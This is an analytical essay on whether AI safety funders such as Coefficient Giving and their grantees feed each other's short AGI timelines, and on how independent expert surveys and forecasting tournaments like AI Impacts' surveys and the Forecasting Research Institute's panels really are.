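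How much the result reveals depends on how many entries argued in each direction. Suppose all six winners argued in the sceptical direction, as Yudkowsky says, and judges picked without regard to direction from entries of equal quality. If half of the 135 entries had argued for shorter timelines or higher risk, the chance of none of them winning would be a little over 1%. If only a fifth had, the chance would be about 25%, and six sceptical winners would be unremarkable. Many of the entries are public, so somebody could count them, but nobody in the dispute had.

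The commenter who had raised the superforecasters' low figures was not persuaded either. The commenter said that Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started a similar one before FTX collapsed, and that Open Philanthropy was not excited about the entries. The commenter also pointed out that the opposite story was just as plausible. A foundation that feared looking extreme might welcome superforecasters with more extreme views, who would make it look moderate. If a theory of hidden preferences can explain either result, a single contest is weak evidence for it.

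The judges may simply have rewarded clarity. They said they did not endorse every winning argument, that they liked some entries for their crisp arguments even though they rejected the conclusions, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The employee added that the essays had not changed the judges' views much.

Readers could still have taken the prizes as a statement of the funder's opinion. One commenter was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be treating AI as less urgent at the worst possible moment. Another worried that people would defer to the foundation's choice of essays because of its status and put weak arguments on reading lists. Open Philanthropy had foreseen some of this and asked researchers not to "overanchor" on the winners as the best topics to explore. The staff member who refused to answer the researcher from CHAI had the same worry.

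### Separating conformity from selection

Testimony is most useful for identifying deliberate behaviour. A grantee knows whether she ever wrote 2050 in an application while believing 2030, and a programme officer knows whether she refused to state her view. But neither can easily see the influence that Yudkowsky called implicit. A researcher who gradually comes to find the funder's arguments convincing will sincerely report that the arguments convinced her. The former CHAI researcher allowed that grantees might have conformed to Open Philanthropy's beliefs even though its staff tried to prevent it.

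Testimony is even weaker evidence about whether funders select for certain timelines. A grantee who has always expected AGI soon can truthfully say that no funder ever influenced her, but she can't know whether she would have been funded with a different view. Rejected applicants who left the field are unlikely to see a forum thread on the subject years later. Almost everyone who gave evidence in December 2025 had either worked near the funder or stayed prominent without it.

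People also keep quiet about timelines for reasons unrelated to grants. Yudkowsky disliked the title of *AI 2027*, which he thought would hurt its authors' credibility, but he did not object before publication because he expected objecting to have no effect. A member of the team replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he may have made a mistake. The former CHAI researcher thought that discussing timelines was often harmful because it polarised people and wasted time. An outsider who counts only stated views will miss such silences or mistake them for agreement.

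Changes in the funder's own views allow a better test than people's memories. The commenter who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 once gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and now gives more than 50% by about 2031. If grantees say what the funder likes to hear, they should have given long timelines around 2020 and short ones now, and their timelines should have shifted more than those of people without grants. No one seems to have collected the dated statements needed to check this.

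No survey seems to have asked AI safety grantees whether they adjust their stated timelines for funders. Asking directly would invite denials, but survey researchers can estimate how common a behavior is without anyone having to admit to it. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have given a funder a timeline I did not believe". The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. With 200 grantees, the estimate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the survey would reliably detect the behavior only if well over a quarter of them had done it. It would also miss grantees who had come to believe the funder's timeline.

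## Do funders treat grantees' urgency as evidence?

The suspected loop exists only if funders form their view of AI partly from their grantees. Much of that influence would happen in unrecorded conversations, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving's leaders wrote down why they think time is short. Berger gave his reasons in the March letter. Emily Oehlsen almost certainly wrote the other account, the late-summer post about scaling up AI and biosecurity grants. The post's author had led that grantmaking for eighteen months, and according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Emily Oehlsen*, she is the organisation's president and leads its work on AI and biosecurity.

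Berger and Oehlsen were also recruiting staff and founders, so they had some motive to choose reasons that would persuade strangers. "Our grantees seem worried" is not such a reason, so leaving it out would be only weak evidence that it didn't influence them.

### The reasons they gave

In Coefficient Giving's letter, Berger first admitted that people who expected AGI soon had made "much more accurate" predictions than he had. He thought there might have been a lull in mid-2025, and joked in a footnote that timelines seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter. He then listed changes since, from new models to AI that does substantial engineering work. In Coefficient Giving's post, Oehlsen's first reason was that "many experts" now thought transformative AI might come sooner than they had previously thought. She separately attributed her own change of mind mostly to what AI can do and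 how much it earns.

| Reason | Given by | Where the evidence comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with short timelines predicted better than he did | Berger | Forecasters he did not name | Opinions, judged by results |
| New models: Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 | Berger | Anthropic and Google | Outside the funded field |
| Epoch's capabilities index is not slowing | Berger | Epoch AI, a grantee | Grantee's measurement |
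| METR's time horizon is speeding up | Berger | METR, not known to be a grantee | Measurement from inside the field |
| AI tools helped to build another AI product and wrote a C compiler | Berger | Anthropic | Outside the funded field |
| Models reached test scores sooner than most forecasters predicted | Berger | Forecasting Research Institute, a grantee | Grantee's measurement |
| Many experts expect transformative AI sooner | Oehlsen | Experts she did not name | Opinions, possibly including grantees' |
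| People who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct | Oehlsen | People she did not name | Opinions, judged by results |
| Rapid progress in capabilities | Oehlsen | Not stated | Unclear |
| Agentic coding (AI that carries out whole programming jobs) | Oehlsen | AI companies' products | Outside the funded field |
| Revenue growth at the leading AI companies | Oehlsen | Their customers | Outside the funded field |
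| Her own daily use of AI | Oehlsen | Her own experience | Outside the funded field |

Neither account cited a grantee's urgency or any named grantee's opinion. Five of the twelve reasons come from outside AI safety philanthropy, and three are measurements. If grantees' alarm shaped either account, it did so through the three reasons about other people's views.

Those three are hard to trace because Berger and Oehlsen did not say whose views they meant. Her "experts" could be academics whom no safety funder pays, which would make them a useful outside check. They could also be staff at AI companies, or researchers on Coefficient Giving's own grants. Berger's passage links to a social media post by Cotra, who worked for him until 2025, and to a podcast episode about AGI timelines from 80,000 Hours, a large grantee. But a link may only illustrate a point that the writer had already accepted,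 so I consider these links no more than a hint.

The funder has also lost much of its ability to check such views against its own. Berger reported that Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had all left during 2025. In 2020 Open Philanthropy could compare an outsider's date with a model its own staff had built, whatever that model's faults. In March 2026 Berger wrote that he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn outside work on AI strategy into grantmaking plans, and that rebuilding an AI research team might be a priority for the year. He named METR and the research organisation Forethought as good homes for that outside work, and said that Coefficient Giving could support some of it. A funder in that position will rely more on other organisations, including ones it funds, for its view of AI.

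### Being wrong in the same direction every year

Berger acknowledges that others predicted better than he did. That is a respectable reason for him to change his mind, but someone could make better predictions than his and still be badly wrong about AGI. He spent most of his career at the foundation on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the last few years he half expected progress to slow down.

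Berger's own record of three such disappointments could justify a large change in his view, without anyone else's opinion. Suppose he had started with even odds between two views, one giving a 50% chance of a slowdown in any year and the other giving 10%. Three years without a slowdown are (0.9 / 0.5)³, or about 5.8, times as likely on the second view, so he should then be about 85% confident in it.

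He would have learned that next year will probably be fast as well, but much less about when AGI arrives, because that depends on how far the trend has to run and whether it lasts that long. In the thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter took Yudkowsky's half-joking public statements to imply that AI able to kill everyone would come in about 2028 to 2030. The commenter guessed that Cotra's 2020 forecast implied about 2056 for the same kind of AI, so Yudkowsky would be closer if it came before 2037. Even after years of faster progress than expected, the commenter gave Yudkowsky only a 55% chance of being closer than Cotra.

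Berger acknowledged part of this problem. After writing that continued fast progress now looked to him like the default, he added a footnote calling this "exactly the sort of extrapolative expectations dynamic that can drive bubbles". In a financial bubble, people buy because prices have risen, and their buying pushes prices up further, so they seem to have been right until the buying stops. The parallel is imperfect, because belief alone does not make an AI model better at programming. But investors who expect fast progress pay for larger training runs, which produce some of the progress they expected. Anyone who extrapolates from past progress is therefore also assuming that investors will keep paying.

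### Measurements and opinions

Epoch AI's index combines models' results on many tests into one score. Although Epoch AI is a grantee, its index is a different kind of evidence from an employee's remark that AGI feels close. Whoever makes a measurement has to choose a procedure and then accept the result, and other people can rerun the tests or dispute the method. Someone who hears an opinion cannot easily tell what evidence it is based on, or whether she has already counted that evidence.

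Suppose a programme officer gives even odds to fast and slow progress. A new reading of the index is twice as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow, so she moves to 67% for fast progress. A grantee then tells her that he has shortened his timelines. If he did so only because he read the same index, and would have done so whether progress was fast or slow, she should stay at 67%. If he has also tested an unreleased model, and what he saw is one and a half times as likely if progress is fast, she should move to 75%. His opinion should change her estimate only to the extent that it reflects evidence she doesn't have, so a sensible officer would ask him what that evidence is.

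Some grantees do have evidence that a foundation would not otherwise get. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research was one of two main groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face. Berger also wrote in his letter that funders should stay open to grantees' "stronger local context and knowledge" and should not treat them as subcontractors. This is right for most causes. But an AI charity's timeline might come from its funder's reports, unlike a malaria charity's knowledge of rural clinics, so the same openness carries a risk that it does not carry in global health.

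Funders can still bias measurement, mostly by choosing which measurements get made. A funder might receive two proposals for tracking AI progress, one in software, where AI's abilities double every four months, and one in household robots, where they double every two years. If the funder is worried about AI that speeds up its own development, it has good reason to pay for the software measure. Two years later that measure has risen 64-fold, which anyone can verify, but nobody knows that the other would have risen only twofold. Anyone who treats the published curve as the speed of AI progress in general will overestimate that speed, even though the funder distorted no results.

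Publicity works in the same way. Berger's letter reproduces METR's rising chart of time horizons, and a nearly flat one would have been less likely to appear there. But Berger also linked to METR's own note on the limitations of its time horizon measure, which counts against a simple story of bias. So does Coefficient Giving's renewed grant to Epoch AI, which will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI as well as more testing. If progress is slow, economic data are where that would be most likely to show up.

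The accuracy results from the Forecasting Research Institute may matter more for the loop than either curve. According to Berger, models had been reaching benchmark scores much faster than most superforecasters or domain experts predicted, and the domain experts had done better than the superforecasters. A funder who accepts this will reasonably listen more to people who work on AI and less to skilled generalists. But those people are also more likely to hold the funder's grants, so the evidence gives the funder a good reason to rely on a group that is less independent of it.

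### How outside is the outside evidence?

AI companies' revenue is evidence almost entirely independent of what funders and grantees tell each other, because customers do not pay for AI because a safety foundation is worried. It also persuaded Coefficient Giving's staff. In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, the deputy director for AI and biosecurity, wrote to his family and friends about how AI could transform the world. Coefficient Giving published the letter in May as *A personal letter on transformative AI*, with a note that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $45 billion, five times the December figure cited in the letter.

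The funder's donors have a connection to that revenue. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his and Tuna's stake was later worth an estimated $500 million. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy and, Tuna said, to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both still heavily exposed to AI's fortunes. These ties don't make the sales figures less true, but they do mean that when AI companies grow, AI safety funders may have more money to give as well as more reason to worry.

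When Rosenfeld posted his letter (Rosenfeld, 2026, *A personal letter on transformative AI*) on the Effective Altruism Forum, he was unusually careful to say that he was not a subject-matter expert and that he wouldn't update on his specific claims "as independent evidence". He had worked on AI risk at the foundation for a couple of years, but had only in the previous few months begun to feel that transformative AI was likely and perhaps very close. If every funder and grantee attached a similar warning to their own timelines, it would be much easier to tell how much they were relying on each other's views.

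### When the funder asks for bigger plans

Oehlsen encourages grantees to bring bigger plans, including more spending on computing power and higher salaries, though she also wrote that not every organisation should grow and that the foundation will keep turning down good proposals. This encouragement makes a large request a weaker sign of urgency.

Suppose that, without prompting, 40% of grantees who are worried that time is short would ask for double their budget, compared with 10% of those who aren't. A request to double is then four times as likely from a worried grantee, which makes it considerable evidence of the grantee's view. Now suppose grantmakers have asked everyone to think bigger, and 90% of the worried grantees and 70% of the others ask for double. The request is now only about 1.3 times as likely from a worried grantee, and a refusal is three times as likely from an unworried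 one. A funder that prompts its grantees should therefore look most closely at refusals, but Oehlsen's post describes grantees who agreed.

Grantees' urgency is even weaker evidence about AI timelines when the funder helped to create the grantee. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Coefficient Giving now also looks for founders itself through *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives that opens with the claim that the world is not ready for transformative AI. Most people who apply will already agree with that claim. Their applications can show how many capable people want to work on the problem, but they are poor evidence of when AGI will come.

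Faster grantmaking makes all of this harder to notice. Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. The reform gives more say to the grantmakers who know the applicants best. They also hear the most urgency, and now have less time to ask where it came from.

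### A grantmaker who counts forecasters

The clearest written case of someone at a funder treating the field's opinions as evidence comes from outside AI safety. In 2026 a grantmaker who funds alternatives to animal protein argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that colleagues in animal welfare and global health were not preparing for AGI. The grantmaker thought AGI or transformative AI was at least 50% likely to arrive within one to six years. The first piece of evidence on the grantmaker's list was that leading forecasters had shortened their timelines over the previous ten months. The post named Ryan Greenblatt, Cotra, and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

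Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee. Cotra produced the funder's 2020 forecast, but she now works at METR, which does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also gets its main funding elsewhere. In 2026 it reported that its timelines had shortened over three months, and that Kokotajlo had moved his median for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder from late 2029 to an earlier date.

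The rest of the list included the Hugging Face attack, warnings from AI companies, reports that coding agents had sped up work at those companies, and a model that had outgrown METR's tests. The three forecasters would have been following all of these closely, so the list probably counts some evidence twice, once directly and once through the forecasters' reactions to it. The grantmaker also advised colleagues to read and listen to so much about AI that they develop a tacit sense of what matters. That may be a good way to learn a subject, but it can also leave people unable to name the sources of their timelines.

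Still, this falls short of the loop. The grantmaker funds work on food, and the post gives no sign that the three forecasters' groups depend on that money or could win a grant by impressing the grantmaker. The post's author described it as written quickly and about 70% likely to be right in some version. The post looks more like the path through a second funder. If AI safety grantmakers later cited worry among animal-welfare grantmakers as an outside opinion, some of that worry would have started with the AI safety grantmakers' own grantees and former staff.

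### Acting on short timelines without believing them

All of this assumes that a funder's conduct reveals its beliefs. Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, made a good argument against that assumption in the December 2025 thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. A 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action". He spent much of those years asking what the foundation should do if it had ten years left, or five, or three. He compared himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge but doesn't need a full forecast of its price.

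Others in the thread remembered it the same way. One wrote that many staff thought they could do more good in worlds where AGI came early and the risk was high, and thought that most AI safety money was aimed at those worlds. They also pointed out that a possibility can strongly influence grants even if every grantmaker considers it unlikely. The researcher who had worked at CHAI agreed that people almost always want to act on the shorter timelines, because those worlds are easier to influence.

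A funder can prefer an urgent project without thinking early AGI is likely. Suppose an urgent project does 10 units of good if AGI comes within ten years and 1 unit if it comes later, while a patient project does nothing in the early case and 3 units in the late one. The urgent project is the better choice if the chance of early arrival exceeds one in six. If it would do 30 units of good in the early case, the threshold falls to about 6%. An outsider who sees the funder choose the urgent project can infer that the funder's probability of early AGI is above the threshold, but doesn't know what the threshold is.

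Yudkowsky was not persuaded that preparing for a possibility is as good as believing in it. He thought that when a funder tells researchers that AGI is probably many years off and unlikely to kill everyone, but asks them to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. Karnofsky answered that the people with the shortest timelines had wanted worse things. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. There was also a common attitude that grantmakers should give out as much money as possible, and he did not wish there had been more of it, even if AGI was a year away. Oehlsen's post comes closer to that attitude. She wrote that moving money was not the goal, but she used the rising grant totals as a proxy for how many good opportunities the foundation was finding.

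Karnofsky's argument implies that nobody can infer a funder's timeline from its budget. It does not apply to what Berger and Oehlsen wrote, because both said outright that their expectations had changed. Oehlsen added that she was uncertain, and that most of the foundation's work would be worth doing even under long timelines. In September 2026 Berger told Smith that the foundation's early interest in AI had rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". So the foundation seems to have first acted on an outcome it thought unlikely and has since come to think it fairly likely. Seeing that change requires dated statements of probability, because the grants alone could not have revealed it.

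The argument works for grantees too. A charity that plans for AGI in 2029 may give that a 15% chance and think its work matters most in that case. Its appeals will sound just like those of a charity that is sure of the date. A funder that treats those appeals as forecasts would make the same mistake as an outsider who treats the funder's spending as a forecast. Funders could ask each applicant for a probability, separately from the plan, by adding one line to the application form. Betting also separates probability from importance, since nobody should stake money on early AGI merely because it would be important. One reader answered Rosenfeld's post by offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

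Funders can spend faster for reasons unrelated to when they expect AGI. When Coefficient Giving gave the charity evaluator GiveWell $1 billion in 2026, the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* concluded that AI wealth and short timelines were now determining how much is spent on bednets. The post gives better evidence for the role of wealth than for the role of timelines. It quotes Coefficient Giving as expecting future funds to depend on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets", and it reports that the foundation had halved its bar for how much good a grant must do per dollar. A funder that expected to become much richer would lower its bar regardless of when it expected AGI. Coefficient Giving also mentioned AI's potential to transform global health, but that is a belief about what AI can do and only loosely about when.

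Its main donors are in a hurry anyway. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, the pace at which a fortune shrinks. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. If the total grew by 7% a year, they would have to give away about $1.5 billion annually to keep it level, but they gave a little over $600 million in fiscal 2025. Oehlsen also cited a possible wave of new donors as a reason for speed. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today would help them use that wave well.

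### What another funder writes

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a useful comparison because it has promised sums of the same order without talking about timelines. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the foundation pledged in March to give $1 billion over the next year. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that it wanted AI to help solve hard problems and society to be resilient "as AI advances". He gave no date and did not cite any expert's change of mind. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes spending on health and jobs alongside an AI resilience programme that covers model safety, protection for young users and preparedness for biological threats.

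Tuna's explanation to Forbes India is closer to Taylor's than to Oehlsen's. She talked about competitive pressure among companies and said AI is developing so fast that society and institutions might struggle to keep up. Someone could hold that view whether their median AI timeline is 2030 or 2050. It is based on the pace of AI development, which anyone can observe, so a grantee's alarm would add little to it.

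The OpenAI Foundation is not neutral, though. It owns a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, so it may prefer to talk about resilience than about how soon OpenAI's product could become dangerous. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on life sciences, and Berger told Smith that the organisations try to share notes. If the OpenAI Foundation does publish a timeline, it might therefore not be independent of Coefficient Giving's views.

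## Are expert surveys and forecasting platforms independent checks?

People outside the circle of funders and grantees, such as machine-learning researchers, forecasters with good records, and users of public prediction websites, can help show whether the two groups are repeating each other. Their forecasts are a useful check only if they formed them separately, which depends on who paid for the forecasts, who made them, and what those people had read beforehand.

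Most of these checks are not financially independent. Coefficient Giving has funded AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, and only Samotsvety has no traceable funder. But funding is an imperfect measure of independence, since an unpaid forecaster may have spent years talking to grantees, and a researcher paid $50 to fill in a questionnaire may never have heard of the foundation behind it.

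### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest survey, whose answers date from December 2024 but were published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

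Nine in ten people did not answer, so those who did could be unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses this for the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace, who wrote the FAQ, thinks AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share of respondents.

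That limit also caps how much the safety community could have shifted the date. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. If the whole 10.3% had been certain of this, the average probability among the other respondents would be (50 − 10.3) / 89.7, or about 44%. Excluding the 10.3% would move the date later by some years, but a small group of worried people could not have produced it on their own.

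Filling other gaps in the sample would probably make the forecast date earlier. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond in 2023, and expected such machines sooner than others did. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Including more company researchers in the survey would therefore probably have made the date earlier, but would also have introduced their employers' interests.

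In the FAQ, Grace also responds to the charge that AI Impacts wants to please its funders. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a good reply to the suspicion that somebody bent the results, but a weaker one to the suspicion that funders' interests affected which surveys were done. Money may have been easy to find because AI safety funders were interested in these questions, while researchers who wanted to survey their colleagues about something else had to look elsewhere for funding.

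### The question on tasks and the question on jobs

AI Impacts' most prominent survey question is about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18.

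The same surveys give a much later date for automating every occupation. In 2024, the 50% year was 2098, 56 years after the date for automating every task. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it makes little sense for occupations to come later. AI Impacts assigns question variants at random, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a gap in the first survey too, where the median respondent put the 50% date for full automation of labour 100 years away.

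Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording contribute. In his review of forecasts for 80,000 Hours, Todd wondered whether respondents imagine a world where machines do everything better but people still work as priests. He also considered that they might not have thought carefully about the questions.

Anyone who quotes a single date from the survey therefore has to choose between 2042, from the question on tasks, and 2098, from the question on jobs. Todd reports both questions, but his summary table has room for only one, and he uses the question on tasks. That is defensible, because AI that could do every task would matter enormously even if some jobs survived. But if everyone in a field makes the same choice, the survey will seem to support short timelines more strongly than its respondents did.

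Even a single date from a survey depends on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts either gives respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, or gives them fixed years and asks for the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a smooth curve to each person's few points and combine the curves, and both steps call for judgement. Suppose three people see a 50% chance of AI arriving within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively. The median of their answers is 20 years and the mean is 43. If each person assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance within about 23 years. None of these methods is wrong, so a change of a year or two between surveys means little unless analysts handled both surveys in the same way.

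### What moved the researchers

The timing of the changes is more informative than the dates themselves about whether AI progress or the loop shortened timelines. Cotra published her forecast in 2020 and Karnofsky promoted it in 2021, but the researchers' date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by twelve years between the 2022 survey and the October 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those surveys, in November 2022.

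Most of these researchers probably never read a funder's report on timelines, and the pattern suggests that they were reacting to AI itself. Cotra, the funder's analyst, moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 before ChatGPT came out, so she shifted in the same direction as the outsiders, but earlier. That is more consistent with her noticing something early than with her hearing her own views repeated by others.

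AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in the earlier surveys and from six in 2023, so part of the twelve-year change could come from asking different people. Grace reports that the wider pool gave similar answers on existential risk, but its dates may still have differed. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because both surveys used the same six venues.

One survey can also slightly influence the next, because the invitations link to earlier rounds. Grace argues that this is harmless because the linked pages do not emphasise extinction, but one of them, the abstract of the 2016 paper, is entirely about timelines. A respondent who clicked on it in 2023 would have seen an old and rather late date before giving their own. If this had any effect, it probably made the answers later, so it can't explain why they moved so much earlier.

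The researchers did not become advocates of the funders' agenda when their timelines shortened. In 2024 they were asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Portfolio contrasts this with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. But a grantee who cites the researchers' dates to support an urgent appeal is adding an urgency that many of those researchers do not share.

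### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament relied on skilled forecasters and paid them to forecast. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 169 participants as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, only some of them in AI. They forecast first alone and then in teams, in four stages over four months. The institute gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast better. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards people for predicting what other capable forecasters will say.

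Reciprocal scoring works if the truth is the easiest thing for thoughtful people to agree on. It also rewards participants who know the conventional opinion and expect others to repeat it. A tournament that uses it is therefore a good way to find out what well-informed people think, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if each had been paid only for accuracy.

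The main timeline question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which a judge tries to expose it as a machine, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Another question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050. The five AI experts who answered gave 9% and 46%.

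Five people is a small sample, and only nine AI experts answered the question with the four tests, so the tournament is mainly evidence about superforecasters. Their answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% thought it at least 50% likely by 2070. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, although that question used a stricter definition, under which cheap AI could fully replace human labour.

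The third kind of independence requires that forecasters had not read the forecasts they were supposed to check, and their written reasons show that some had. One team noted that Cotra, "who wrote the biological anchors report from OpenPhil", had shortened her timelines, and in the same passage cited the falling dates on Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey with its median of 2059. The team also quoted Karnofsky's probabilities, and on another question remarked that it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people like Cotra who had thought hard about the subject. One team's notes therefore drew on three apparently separate sources for a timeline, together with the funder's own forecast.

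The superforecasters had read the funder's work but did not adopt its date. Other teams pointed out that enthusiasts had often predicted AI too early, and some thought Metaculus was too optimistic about technology. When Hadshar and her colleagues put the superforecasters' forecasts of spending and computing into Cotra's model, it gave a median of about 2080, compared with her own 2040. The superforecasters' disagreement was honest, but it doesn't show that they knew better, because their forecasts of training costs soon proved far too low.

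Working in teams did affect the forecasts. Over the course of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for the four-test system shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged by averaging their opinions as much as by sharing evidence. Forecasts from eighty people who have talked for four months provide less evidence than forecasts from eighty independent people, regardless of who funded the discussions.

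### The panel that forecasts itself

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, lists Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls as funders. Unlike the tournament, LEAP can survey the same people again to track who has changed their mind.

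The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 survey wave. The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

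People who quote "2050" usually drop the condition. The experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 if the condition holds, and an 80% chance that it holds. Their overall chance by that year is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it shows that the unconditional date is later than 2050.

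The date also refers to the panel's agreement, not directly to AGI, and a similar design had already led to a misreported result in the first wave. The white paper described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. Titotal, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had really asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Another user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed the error first.

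A forecast of the panel's opinion can differ a good deal from a forecast of the world. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel will report it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That forecaster should put the chance that the panel reports rapid progress at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. Asking what percentage of panellists will report rapid progress is a third question. If the institute's own staff confused the three questions, respondents probably did too, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had.

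The institute corrected the wording, and the white paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, saying they can check such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. They also said that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the error did not overturn them. titotal still wanted the institute to also ask experts how likely the rapid scenario is, which seems right, since that is the number people want to quote.

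Bouchard also raised an objection that correcting the text cannot resolve, because respondents had already read the scenarios. The slowest of the three included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Bouchard considered even this very unlikely. Respondents who agreed would have had no scenario that matched their view, and might have come to see fast progress as normal.

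The 2026 AGI question doesn't use the scenarios, but it still depends on the panel's verdict. If AGI arrived in 2040 and half the panel took five years to acknowledge it, the correct answer would be 2045. A footnote in the post also summarises the definition as outperforming "the top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text. These problems make the 2050 answer hard to interpret, though they don't suggest that anyone biased it towards the funder's opinion. It is about twenty years later than the date by which Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not.

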